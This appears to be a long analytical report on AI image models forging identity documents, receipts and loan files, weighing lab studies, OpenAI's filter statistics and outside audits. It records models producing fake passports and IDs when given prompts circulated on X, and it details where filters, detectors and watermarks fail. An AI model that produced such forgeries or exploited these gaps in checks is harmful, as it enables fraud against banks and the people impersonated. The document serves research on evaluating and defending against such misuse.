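Musielak's post quickly inspired people in India to use ChatGPT to make pictures of two common documents, the Aadhaar card, which carries a 12-digit national identity number, and the PAN card, which carries a taxpayer's account number. According to Business Today's *AI and fake IDs* (2025), the fakes closely resembled the real cards, but some had jumbled text, and their numbers matched no real identifiers. Current Aadhaar cards also have a QR code that the issuing authority digitally signs. A model can draw a lookalike code, but it cannot produce the authority's signature for invented data, so scanning the card with the official app would expose it as fake.

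In November 2025, a week after Google released its image model Nano Banana Pro, Harveen Singh Chadha of the Indian company Sarvam AI used it to create Aadhaar and PAN cards for a fictitious "Twitterpreet Singh". According to NDTV's *Bengaluru Techie Flags AI Misuse After Creating Fake Aadhaar, PAN Cards* (2025), he wrote that the model could make fake cards "with extremely high precision" and that older image-checking systems were "doomed to fail". The coverage suggests that the images had improved since April, but the April and November images were selected examples from two different models, and nobody scored them on a common scale.

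Like Musielak, Chadha showed that the model would make realistic-looking identity documents and predicted that they would be accepted, but he did not report submitting the cards to any checking system. OECD's *Google's AI Tool Sparks Identity Fraud Fears in India* (2025), an AI-written entry in its public AI incident monitor, classed the case as a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, because the coverage reported no actual harm. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Cheque Sparks Fraud Concerns in India* (2026), the monitor's entry on a viral bank cheque made with ChatGPT Images 2.0, also recorded no actual harm.

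Google's reaction is as uncertain as OpenAI's. In *Bengaluru techie creates fake PAN, Aadhaar proofs using Nano Banana Pro*, KVN wrote that Google had disabled the creation of government-issued cards. He quoted no announcement from Google, and his evidence was a single attempt in which Gemini refused to make a PAN card for Bruce Wayne. Without a result for the same request from before Chadha's post, the refusal doesn't show that anything had changed.

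One user replied to Chadha that Google embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark, in its images, and that the Gemini app can detect it. Chadha answered that no one would scan every proof of identity that way. Others objected that the invented details would not match official data, and that looking at a card isn't verification. Chadha asked whether hotels and airports really scan the Aadhaar cards people show them.

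This moved the argument from remote checks to a clerk glancing at a printed card. Chadha may well be right that such inspections are weak, though he didn't test one. But a clerk who never scans the code or consults a record could also be fooled by a card made with an image editor and a printer. The model might reduce the time and skill a forger needs there without making the card any more likely to pass.

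## Laboratory tests of AI-made identity documents

Musielak and Chadha each showed one set of images they had picked themselves. Other researchers have tested AI-made and AI-edited documents more systematically, though on a small scale, and their results seem to conflict. A document examiner found the fakes clearly deficient, while people in another test could not tell edited images from real ones.

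### An expert's examination

For *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (December 2025), Vinogradov imitated a fraudster with little technical skill by using image models without retraining them and giving them fairly simple instructions. Some of the models were open-source and others were commercial, including versions of OpenAI's GPT Image and Google's Nano Banana. In some tests, the models generated a document image from scratch. In others, they edited an existing picture to put the document in an everyday setting or change its portrait or text. Vinogradov then inspected the results as a document examiner would, considering how genuine documents are manufactured.

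The models reproduced the general look of real documents, including the layout, colors and structure, but not the fine physical detail that comes from their materials and printing methods. Quality varied a lot between models, but this failure recurred in every task. Vinogradov concluded that models used in this way are a "limited threat" where a service examines a document's material and texture, and that the risk of forensically convincing fakes may be overestimated.

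He also offered an explanation for the alarm on social media over Musielak's post. People look at faces all day and have a feel for what a real one looks like, but few have studied a passport closely, so he expects an average person to spot a mediocre fake face more easily than a mediocre fake document. He did not test this.

Vinogradov calls his study qualitative and his examples illustrative. He was the only examiner and knew which images a model had made, so, unlike a bank's reviewer, he could not mistake a fake for a real document. He gave no scores, so readers can't calculate how often the models failed or by how much. Privacy law prevented him from publishing his experiments on real identity documents, so readers can't check those observations either. He also didn't submit any image to a working identity check.

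Vinogradov's findings describe the models of late 2025, and nobody has published a similar examination of their successors. His examples include GPT Image 1.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT Image 2.5. The newer model's edits of ordinary photographs impressed the photography blog PhotoWorkout (*We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos*), but better portraits and street scenes do not prove that AI-made documents have improved as much.

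Vinogradov's main caveat is that much of the detail he relied on is hard for both people and software to see in a poor picture, and that below a certain quality nobody can reliably tell whether a document is genuine. This weakens his reassuring conclusion considerably, because remote applicants take their pictures with whatever phone they own. He recommends that services require sharp images or a short video of the document as the applicant tilts it, but a service that does so will also turn away some honest customers with bad cameras or bad light.

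He did not think the models' shortcomings were a fundamental barrier to a motivated forger either. Citing a circular from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, he noted that manipulated documents had already passed real checks, and inferred that some services check little more than general appearance. Such a service may accept a fake that an examiner would reject. Because his study relied on an expert's judgment of how the fakes looked, it does not show how often real checks would accept them.

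### Text in Chinese and Bengali

In their July 2026 survey, Das and colleagues tested whether a model can correctly write text in different scripts on a document. In 200 attempts to edit text fields, the characters were correct in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. They call this weakness "script-dependent generative instability" and propose that document-checking software look for it.

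The survey does not identify the model or models tested, or how many of the 200 attempts were in each language. If each language had about a third, the models succeeded roughly 8 times in Chinese and 4 times in Bengali. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't establish that Bengali is harder than Chinese. The gap between either language and English is far too large to be due to chance.

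To measure uplift, it is more important to compare the models with an ordinary image editor, which sets text from a font and has no trouble with Chinese or Bengali characters. The models were much worse than an editor at this one task, so someone who already had a template would have gained nothing by letting a model write the name.

Later models are better at writing non-English text, but the improvement is uneven. *LoGAN* (2026), a paper on adapting lettering from one language to another, describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as "significantly better" than its predecessor at both East Asian and other non-English text. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), written by the Chinese model's developers, says the model wrote Chinese text with negligible errors, but bases this on examples the developers selected.

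In October 2026, *UltraText Bench* (2026) compared English and Chinese text across many image generators. At one of its test levels, GPT Image 1.5 scored 77.21 in English and only 18.22 in Chinese, a pattern similar to the survey's. An open-weight model showed the reverse, scoring 57.67 in English and 83.23 in Chinese, so trouble with Chinese is specific to certain models rather than inherent to image generation. The benchmark also found that models can produce clear but incorrect text, which is useless for a name on an identity document. One model scored 74.41 for clarity but 40.75 for writing what the user had asked for.

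*MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) provides the broadest evidence that includes Bengali. It took 300 poster designs, produced each in 12 languages with native speakers' help, and had 12 image-editing systems, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2, make the same changes in every language. All the systems did markedly worse in some languages than in others, with the largest losses in Hebrew and Arabic and the smallest in Dutch and Spanish. They often preserved a poster's layout and background but distorted the written characters. Another AI model did most of the grading, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of native speakers on a sample of 240 edits.

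None of this work used identity documents, where the text is small and has to fit a fixed space. No published study appears to have repeated the survey's test with newer models. The 12% figure for Chinese is probably too low for the best current systems, and there is much less evidence for Bengali. For either language, a checking system that relied on spotting malformed characters would catch fewer fakes as the models improved.

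### Nine detectors and 140 fake cards

In a separate experiment, Das and colleagues tested whether software could recognize fake cards made with AI. They used generative editing to replace the text and portraits on 140 card designs, then printed the results on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices, producing 560 attack images, and added 136 images of genuine documents taken under similar conditions. The test therefore covered presentation attacks but not injection attacks.

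Four of the nine detectors were general-purpose models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The researchers asked each one whether a document was authentic and how confident it was. The other five were specialist systems that researchers had built or retrained to spot manipulated or re-photographed documents. Two of them had ties to the DeepID Challenge, a contest in detecting altered identity documents. None had been trained on the cards in the test, as far as the researchers could ensure.

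At the default setting, GPT-5 accepted 37.14% of the attacks (its APCER) and rejected 5.88% of the genuine cards (its BPCER). The nine detectors accepted similar shares of the attacks, from 24.29% to 37.14%, but the share of genuine cards they rejected varied widely. The table shows the results for genuine cards when the researchers tightened the settings.

| Setting | Genuine cards GPT-5 rejected | Range across the nine detectors |
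|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.88% | 0% to 82.35% |
| Admits 10% of attacks | 26.47% | 26.47% to 97.06% |
| Admits 5% of attacks | 32.35% | 32.35% to 100% |
| Admits 1% of attacks | 78.24% | 73.04% to 100% |

At the strictest setting, every detector rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards, which would be unworkable for any bank. All nine detectors would also have failed the far more lenient NIST limit of 10% for each kind of error, because even the best one rejected over a quarter of the genuine cards when it admitted 10% of attacks.

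The percentages are less precise than they look. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, four photographs of one card are not independent tests, so the 560 attack images carry little more information than 140 would. The 136 genuine images probably came from 34 documents photographed four times each. All the default-setting rates in the results correspond to whole numbers out of 140 or 34, which would be unlikely if the researchers had counted every image separately. This suggests that they counted cards, although according to the survey they counted images.

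On that reading, GPT-5 accepted 52 of 140 fake cards and rejected 2 of 34 genuine ones. Its true error rates on cards like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 46% for fake cards and about 1% to 20% for genuine ones. GPT-5 Mini rejected no genuine cards, and the survey puts the upper limit of its error rate on them at 2.68% by treating the 136 images as independent. If the calculation used the 34 documents instead, the limit would be about 10%.

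GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini have identical figures for the attack images, down to the third decimal of the average score and its spread. Two different models are unlikely to produce that by chance, so someone may have copied a result into the wrong row, and the 37.14% may belong to only one of them. The survey's abstract also says that even the strongest models have an APCER "above 25%" under security-oriented conditions, but the lowest figure in the results is 24.29%, and another detector scored exactly 25%. The discrepancy amounts to one or two cards and doesn't change the overall finding, but it means the abstract's number is not a measured minimum. These rates also come from the default setting. At the stricter settings, the researchers fixed the APCER in advance at 10% or less.

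Three of the specialist detectors rejected more than 60% of the genuine cards at the default setting, and two had equal error rates slightly above 50%, no better than chance. These results suggest that the detectors cannot handle documents unlike those they trained on, and they might have done as badly on crude fakes. Their errors are therefore weak evidence that AI-made cards are now too good for software to catch.

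Commercial checks may do considerably better. Das and colleagues point to earlier competitions in which systems trained on large private industry collections clearly beat those trained on public data. Few banks would let an unadapted chatbot judge documents on its own, so GPT-5's error rates are a poor guide to how often a bank would accept such cards. They do show that simply asking a general-purpose model of that generation was not a safe substitute for a proper document check.

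### Edited receipts, forms and loan files

The most striking results on human judgment come from financial paperwork. For *AIForge-Doc* (2026), Wu, Zhou and colleagues used two commercial image models to change one number, such as a price, date or telephone number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Each edit took less than a second and cost about one cent. The altered area typically covered 0.9% of the image, and the rest was authentic.

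The researchers then ran three detectors on the images and reported each result as an AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen edited image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. TruFor, a general detector of manipulated images, scored 0.751. DocTamper, a detector made specifically for altered documents, scored 0.563, and GPT-4o scored 0.509.

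Wu and colleagues wrote that these results confirm the forged values are "indistinguishable to automated detectors". That is too strong, because TruFor, given a real and an edited image, would have correctly told which was which about three times in four. The images were also selected for quality. The researchers dropped five of the seven editing systems they tried, mostly because the output was not good enough, and inspected the remaining edits. The scores therefore show how detectors perform on successful edits, and a person using a model casually would produce many worse ones.

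*When the Forger Is the Judge*, an April 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, introduced a second version of the collection. Scam AI, which distributes the collection, lists 3,066 documents edited with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in this version. People shown a real image and an edited one chose correctly 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The paper reports that GPT-Image-2 could not recognize its own fakes either.

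The 50.1% result means that, for these edits, looking at the picture gave people essentially no usable information. It does not mean that people would accept half of all forged receipts, because the participants had to pick one of two images, whereas a clerk sees a single document and may have no reason to suspect it. The clerk might accept nearly all the forgeries, or might catch some because the amount makes no sense for that customer.

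Professional experience may not help much in spotting such edits. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) reported a small study with three people who had worked as loan processors or underwriters. The team started with 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar files, all from one consenting person. AI agents replaced that person's identity with those of three fictitious applicants, leaving the amounts and dates unchanged. Each reviewer carried out an ordinary review of one applicant's files without being told that anything had been altered.

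The reviewers made 132 judgments and cleared the file in 115 of them. In 14 cases (10.6%), they identified something the agents had changed. In the other three, they flagged features that were also in the genuine originals, so counting those as successes would overstate their detection rate. All 14 valid concerns were about details that contradicted each other, not about how a page looked. The team had knowingly left such inconsistencies in many of the files.

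Three reviewers are too few to represent their profession. All the files were forged, so the test couldn't measure how often the reviewers would have flagged genuine ones as fake. Ren and colleagues paid a fixed $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes per file. A real lender might also have called the bank or employer, which would expose even a convincing forgery.

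These studies share a commercial background. Ren, the corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc*, works for Scam AI, which sells software for detecting forged documents and licenses its datasets to companies. The company benefits if human reviewers and existing detectors perform badly. Four people worked on both the loan study and *When the Forger Is the Judge*. Researchers can obtain the two image collections and repeat the detector tests, but the loan study's files are not public.

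### Why an examiner and a layperson disagree

The judges' different tasks largely explain the conflict between these results. Vinogradov looked at whole identity documents, which carry security printing meant to be hard to copy, and he knew what that printing should look like. The participants in the April test looked at a receipt or form with one altered number. Nearly all of the image was real, and a receipt has no security printing to get wrong. The results might have been quite different if the examiner had judged the receipts and the participants had judged the passports.

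An examiner can spend ten minutes on one document and explain what is wrong with it, but software needs a threshold that suits thousands of honest customers as well as a few attackers. Software that flags the same flaw in a fake may also flag wear, glare or an unfamiliar design on a real card. The service then has to loosen the threshold, which lets the fake through even though the software scored it as somewhat suspicious.

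The same fake passport could therefore fail an examiner's inspection, satisfy a hotel clerk and get an inconclusive score from a detector. Trained staff usually see only what the software has flagged, so their skill offers no protection against a fake that the software has passed. Vinogradov's finding is most reassuring for services that collect sharp images and examine them closely, and least reassuring for those that accept any legible upload.

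### The missing comparison with ordinary forgery

None of these studies compares AI with an ordinary forger, so none measures uplift. Vinogradov's negative verdict shows why this matters. The template-based fakes he examined from OnlyFake and a similar seller could also seem convincing at first glance but had flaws an expert would find, so failing an expert's inspection doesn't distinguish AI fakes from older ones. It evidently doesn't make a fake useless to a criminal either, since one of OnlyFake's images passed the check at OKX.

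With little extra work, Das and colleagues could have also tested the detectors on cards with the same designs, edited by hand and printed in the same way. This would have shown whether the detectors accepted more of the AI-made cards. Without that comparison, an APCER of 37% could mean that AI made forgery easier, or that these detectors would have accepted a similar share of any competent fakes.

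*AIForge-Doc* comes somewhat closer. Wu and colleagues compare TruFor's score of 0.751 on their AI edits with its 0.96 on an older collection of manipulated photographs, and DocTamper's 0.563 with its 0.98 on its own test images. They attribute the drop to AI. But the older tests used different pictures, and DocTamper had been trained on images much like those in its own test. The scores might also have dropped on unfamiliar receipts that a person had altered in an image editor. The paper mentions a collection of 6,000 images altered by professional editors, on which detectors trained on computer-made forgeries also failed. Skilled manual work may therefore defeat the same software, at a higher price per image.

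The loan study has no human forger for comparison either. *Agents That Edit Documents* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compared AI agents with a control that had no agent. But it covered financial PDFs, and the control may not have been a person with an image editor.

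## How model developers set and score refusals

Laboratory tests of AI-made documents begin with images that a model has already produced, but a forger using a commercial model must first get a request past the developer's rules and filters. The developer usually publishes the only detailed figures on how well these work. OpenAI has released such figures with several of its image models, but readers can learn much less from them about forged identity documents than their precision suggests.

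### Banning a purpose or a type of document

A developer can ban the use of any picture for a purpose such as fraud. It can also ban a type of picture, such as a government identity card, whatever the user wants it for.

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as they stood in November 2025, restricted use by purpose, barring "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, which covers OpenAI's agent that can act for a user on websites, also restricts use by purpose. It forbids deceiving others for financial gain and impersonating people or organizations "without consent or legal right". Whether an imitation breaks the impersonation rule therefore depends on whether the other person agreed to it, which is separate from what the image shows.

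The choice of rule matters in cases like Musielak's picture of his own passport. He openly called it a replica, so he arguably did nothing that a rule against fraud or impersonation forbids, but a rule against pictures of passports would have stopped him. The same is true of a film crew that needs a prop or a bank's fraud-prevention team that needs test forgeries.

A forgery's purpose is closer to what makes it harmful than the type of document is, but a filter can't detect purpose and users can lie about it, whereas the type is visible in the request and the image. Developers therefore have good reason to enforce rules about purpose partly by checking document type. The Axios reporter's results from April 2025 fit this pattern, since the request for a driver's license was refused but a receipt was easy to make. However, one person's experience doesn't establish what OpenAI's internal rules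 were.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company launched the video model with restrictions on uploading images of photorealistic people and on uploading any video. The image restriction applied equally to users who wanted to animate a family portrait and users who wanted a moving picture of a stranger's face. Such rules are hard to get around with a persuasive prompt, but they lead to more refusals of legitimate requests.

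### The checks on an image request

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the safety report published with the model, describes three checks. Classifiers first screen the request and can refuse it before the system generates anything. A "safety reasoning model", trained to apply OpenAI's content policies, then checks all the text and images that go into the generator, including user uploads. Finally, the same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

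The last of these checks dates back at least to the generator that Musielak used. In its March 2025 addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI (2025) described blocking finished images that broke its policies. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts from three sources, including outside testers who tried to defeat them by hand.

The basic arrangement has stayed the same, but OpenAI has changed how it judges images. In the Images 2.0 card, it reported that its evaluations had moved from "raw taxonomy-matching" toward assessing the real risk of harm. The older method apparently checked whether an image belonged to a forbidden class, while the newer one checks whether it could do damage. A cartoon passport might therefore no longer count as a failure, but OpenAI gave no such example, so the effect on identity documents is a guess. Because of the change, a lower failure rate in a later card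 could come from better filters or from a narrower definition of failure.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a new check that analyzes the uploaded image and the request together, intended to catch malicious edits. This is particularly relevant to identity documents because people have ordinary reasons to upload a photo of their own license or to ask for a change of text in a picture, but the two together may amount to forgery. OpenAI also says that it trained the newer safety model to reason about the intent behind a prompt.

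Images 2.6 followed on November 4, 2026, with faster generation and more precise editing. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it that covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Even if only one in a million of those images were an attempt to forge a document, a hypothetical share, that would be 4,000 attempts a week.

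The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 both warn that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. Neither mentions identity documents, although both describe improvements relevant to forging them. The 2.0 model is better at dense text, and the 2.5 models keep more of the original when they edit an image.

### One test, two success rates

OpenAI tested the safeguards of Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts that it had designed to produce forbidden images across all the categories it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each resulting image ten times and went by the consensus. It found that 685 images broke the policy. OpenAI found that its filters would have stopped 658 of these and missed 27.

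OpenAI reports two success rates for this run, which differ because they divide by different totals:

*catch rate = 658 ÷ 685 = 96.1%*

*safe-output rate = (2,427 + 658) ÷ 3,112 = 99.1%*

The catch rate covers only the forbidden images. The safe-output rate also counts 2,427 images as successes because the grader found them harmless, so it would have been 78.0% even without any filters.

The results for "thinking mode", in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, show how much the two rates can differ. OpenAI ran the same prompts more than twice on average in this mode because the first run produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters well.

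| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the filters | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by the filters | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe-output rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safe-output rate without filters | 78.0% | 93.3% |

The filters missed one forbidden image in eight in thinking mode and one in 25 in standard mode, but thinking mode still had a slightly higher safe-output rate. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so fewer forbidden images reached the filters. ChatGPT made this kind of substitution when it offered the Axios reporter a generic identity card. The catch rate measures only the filters, so the safe-output rate is the better measure of the whole product.

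In standard mode, the request check and the image checks caught the same 469 of the 685 forbidden images. The image checks alone caught another 129, the request check alone caught 60, and 27 got past both. If the two layers had failed independently, about 20 would have got past both. The difference is small and could be partly chance, but it suggests that requests that evade one layer are somewhat more likely to evade the other. If so, adding layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would imply.

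The 27 misses are about one in every 115 prompts, but that rate doesn't measure a forger's chance of success. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so the rate for ordinary traffic should be far lower, though a determined forger's prompts would not be typical of that traffic. An average over many subjects can also hide large differences between them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 3,112 prompts had asked for identity documents. The filters could have missed anywhere from none to 27 of those 100 without changing either headline rate.

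The test also has no counterpart to BPCER. OpenAI did not report how many of the 2,427 harmless images its filters would have blocked, or how they treated requests from honest users. A filter that blocked everything would score 100% on both measures. The figures therefore can't show how much over-refusal came with the 96.1% score, or whether OpenAI could catch more forged documents without also turning away film crews and fraud-prevention teams.

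Finally, the grader decided only whether an image broke OpenAI's policy, so the test measures compliance and leaves acceptance open.

### The wrongdoing category in Images 2.5

The Images 2.5 card is more informative because OpenAI breaks the results down by category. It tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts as a baseline. Overall, the system showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0.

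That last figure is nearly double the 0.87% implied by the Images 2.0 card five months earlier. The difference probably comes from changes in the prompts, grading or configuration, rather than from safeguards that had become much weaker for users. Whatever the cause, readers can compare models within one card, but not numbers from different cards.

Forged documents most plausibly belong to the category "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", though OpenAI doesn't list what the category contains. The card gives percentages without counts, so the counts in the table are inferred from a total of 245 prompts, the smallest that fits all nine percentages for this category. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with each count.

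| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Inferred count shown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 7 of 245 | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| Flare | 87.3% | 9.4% | 3.27% | 8 of 245 | 1.7% to 6.3% |
| Images 2.0 | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 6 of 245 | 1.1% to 5.2% |

If the inference is right, the three models differ by one or two images. A larger total, such as 490, would also fit the percentages. It would narrow Sunburst's range to about 1.7% to 4.7%, which would still overlap heavily with the others.

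Wrongdoing is the only category in which both new models showed unsafe images more often than Images 2.0 did. OpenAI correctly notes that such minor regressions are not statistically significant, but the test could hardly have detected anything except a large change. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Reaching the usual 5% threshold takes at least six such prompts, all favoring the same model. Images 2.0 showed six unsafe images on the 245 prompts, so Sunburst would have had to show at least 12 for the difference to be significant. The results are compatible with no change, a modest improvement or a considerable deterioration.

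The comparison between categories is more reliable. The filters stopped about 78% of the forbidden wrongdoing images that Sunburst would have produced (10.2 ÷ 13.06), compared with about 95% for all categories together and over 99% for sexual content. The interval for wrongdoing, based on the inferred counts, is about 61% to 89%, so the difference from the overall figure is unlikely to be chance. These rates assume that every blocked image would have broken the rules. If some would not have, the true catch rate would be lower.

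A likely reason for the gap is that a filter can recognize sexual content from the picture, whereas an image that helps someone commit a crime, such as a forged receipt, may look ordinary. An identity card is easier to recognize than a receipt, so the filters may do better on forged passports than on wrongdoing in general. They may also do worse, since the category could consist mostly of subjects unrelated to documents. The 2.86% is not a failure rate for fake IDs, and neither the 2.0 nor the 2.5 card gives one.

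OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may contain errors and that the findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. A developer can improve its filters until they handle a fixed set well, but users keep inventing new requests. Outside testers have obtained fake documents from models with such filters.

### Why fraud has no threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangerous capabilities need special precautions. The framework tracks three areas in which a model could create new risks of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still uses these three. Fraud is not among them, so the framework sets no threshold for help with forgery above which OpenAI must add safeguards. OpenAI's usage policies and image filters apply regardless of the framework.

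OpenAI's work on biology shows how it handles a tracked risk. It tried to prompt Images 2.0 to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make a dangerous substance. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and found a few accurate enough to "potentially provide novice uplift". OpenAI then applied the precautions it uses for models with high biological capability, wrote a policy specifically for images and tested its filter on 772 such images, about three times the inferred number of prompts for all wrongdoing in the later card.

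For the 2.5 models, OpenAI also adapted biology and cybersecurity tests designed for language models. It had the image models write their reasoning and final answer inside a picture, then graded only the answer. Neither model reached the "High" threshold in either area, but OpenAI kept the biological precautions.

OpenAI could study forged documents in much the same way, using a document examiner instead of the bioweapons expert. This would fall short of a full uplift study but would still reveal more about forgery than a broad wrongdoing category does.

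Leaving fraud out is defensible if the framework is for severe harm, because one forged passport image rarely causes a catastrophe and banks have other defenses. But fraud does its damage through volume, so judging one image at a time will always make the risk look small. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI also set cybersecurity aside, reasoning that image models cannot create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. That reasoning does not apply to forged documents, because the image itself is what the fraudster needs.

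Developers publish some information about fraud in their reports on misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes scams and fraud among seven areas of harm and draws on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI has described a scam network whose members generated images of forged documents, including passports. These reports show that misuse happens and that companies sometimes detect it, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because they don't include counts of blocked requests or undetected misuse. Anthropic also says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they aren't a representative sample of what fraudsters do.

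### Provenance marks

When the filters let an image through, a provenance mark may still identify it later as AI-made. OpenAI uses C2PA metadata, which is attached to the file, and an invisible watermark in the picture.

With Images 2.0, OpenAI combined the metadata with a watermark and an internal tool for judging whether an image came from its products. The tool helps OpenAI investigate suspicious images, but banks can't use it to check applications. With Images 2.5, OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark to make provenance "more resilient". A shared watermark could make checking more worthwhile for banks, since one detector might cover images from two of the largest developers.

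Neither mark helps unless the recipient looks for it. Chadha objects that no one would look. This is convincing in the case of a hotel clerk but weaker for a remote identity check, where software already analyzes every image and could look for a mark at little extra cost.

Even then, the benefit depends on several conditions holding at once:

*share of fakes caught = share made with a model that adds marks × share whose mark is still readable × share that a service checks*

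If those shares were 30%, 80% and 25% (invented figures), the marks would expose 6% of fakes. Checking every submission would raise this to 24%. The other 76% would either come from tools that add no mark or no longer carry a readable one. Template-based sellers such as OnlyFake would be largely unaffected.

A missing mark is almost no evidence that a document is genuine. A mark is strong evidence that an AI model produced or edited the image, but not that the applicant is a fraudster, because someone who asks ChatGPT to brighten a dark photo of a real license may end up with a marked file. Instead of rejecting every marked image, a service would do better to ask for a new photo taken live in its own app.

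## Outside tests of refusals

Three groups outside the AI companies asked mainstream models for fake identity documents in 2026, and all three got them. Their results differ greatly from the failure rates of about 1% that OpenAI publishes. Much of the difference comes from what each tester asked for and counted as a failure.

### The 92% audit

AI or Not, a company that sells software for detecting AI-made images, tested 16 image models from 14 vendors and announced the results on June 2, 2026. It made 75 attempts to obtain a passport, driver's license or national identity card. A model produced a document "of some quality" in 69 of them, or 92%.

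The headline of the press release, AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), presented the 92% as a share of models. That is impossible with 16 models, since 14 would be 87.5% and 15 would be 93.75%. According to the body of the release, all 16 produced a fake document at least once, so the correct share of models is 100%. The web page for the full report, AI or Not's *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026), gives the 92% as a share of the 69 attempts. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* also reported it as a share of attempts, but The Georgia Virtue's *Audit Finds Most Major AI Image Generators Will Create Fake IDs* repeated the press release's mistake.

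The 92% includes images of very different quality. According to AI or Not's blog post *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026), reviewers graded an image "high-fidelity" if it was plausible and had no noticeable defects, and "low-fidelity" if it was recognizable but visibly flawed. Only five of the 16 models produced any high-fidelity images. Neither the release nor the blog post gives the number of high-fidelity images. It can't be more than 58 of the 75 attempts (77%), because the other eleven models each produced at least one low-fidelity image, and it may be far lower.

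The only other grade was "declined", so the auditors would have had to count a harmless substitute, such as the generic card that ChatGPT gave an Axios reporter in 2025, as either a poor forgery or a refusal.

People judged the images by eye. The blog post mentions "a trained human reviewer", but neither account says how many reviewers there were, what they knew about identity documents, how often they agreed or whether they also saw genuine documents. If the reviewers knew every image was fake, their verdict that some "could deceive a human reviewer" was a prediction about how other people would judge the images.

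AI or Not did not submit any of the images to an identity-checking system, but says it plans to do so in a follow-up. It calls the best images "KYC-grade" in its blog post, though the audit provides no evidence for that label. Elsewhere in the post, AI or Not acknowledges that such an image does not defeat every layer of a modern check on its own.

### Few attempts, spread thinly

Seventy-five attempts on 16 models average fewer than five per model. If a model complied five times out of five, its true compliance rate could be as low as about 48%. The release also advertises coverage of 17 countries and 16 US states, which makes 528 combinations of model and jurisdiction. Seventy-five attempts can have covered at most 14% of them. The release lists 17 states as the "16 most populous" and leaves out Ohio, which has more people than most of them. This error doesn't affect the 92% figure, but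 it suggests nobody checked the release closely.

The pooled percentage also depends on how the company divided its attempts among the models. Suppose one model always complies and another complies half the time. Ten attempts on each would give 75%, while 18 on the first and two on the second would give 95%. Neither public account breaks the attempts down by model. The results also varied with the access route and the user's stated purpose, so a different mix of either could have changed the percentage.

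AI or Not took its requests from posts on X in which people had been showing off their results since late April. This was a sensible way to check whether vendors had closed a publicly known gap. But requests become popular because they work, so the audit probably overstates how often someone would succeed with a request they wrote themselves.

The audit included no legitimate requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the few models that sometimes refused could tell harmful requests from legitimate ones or were just cautious. It also counted every document as a safety failure, although the company was making them for an honest purpose. Under a rule that bans fraud rather than pictures of documents, some of the 69 images may not have broken the vendor's policy.

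The company has a commercial interest in the findings. In its blog post, it advises banks to add AI detection to their checks and says its own detector caught 100% of the fakes. Neither account includes how many genuine documents the detector would have flagged. Catching all 69 images is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

OnlyFake had already been selling finished images for years, so AI or Not's press release also overstates how much has changed when it says that until recently a convincing fake required special printing equipment, access to templates and considerable skill. AI or Not has better evidence that the models make forgery more convenient, since the most capable ones took less than a minute to produce a fake on an ordinary subscription.

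### The Atlantic's hundred images

The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) was published about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April. Its reporter had already used the model to make more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort, including passports and other identity documents, prescriptions, vaccination cards, tax forms, bank alerts and receipts. The article doesn't give the number of identity documents or the number of requests the model refused, so it has no success rate.

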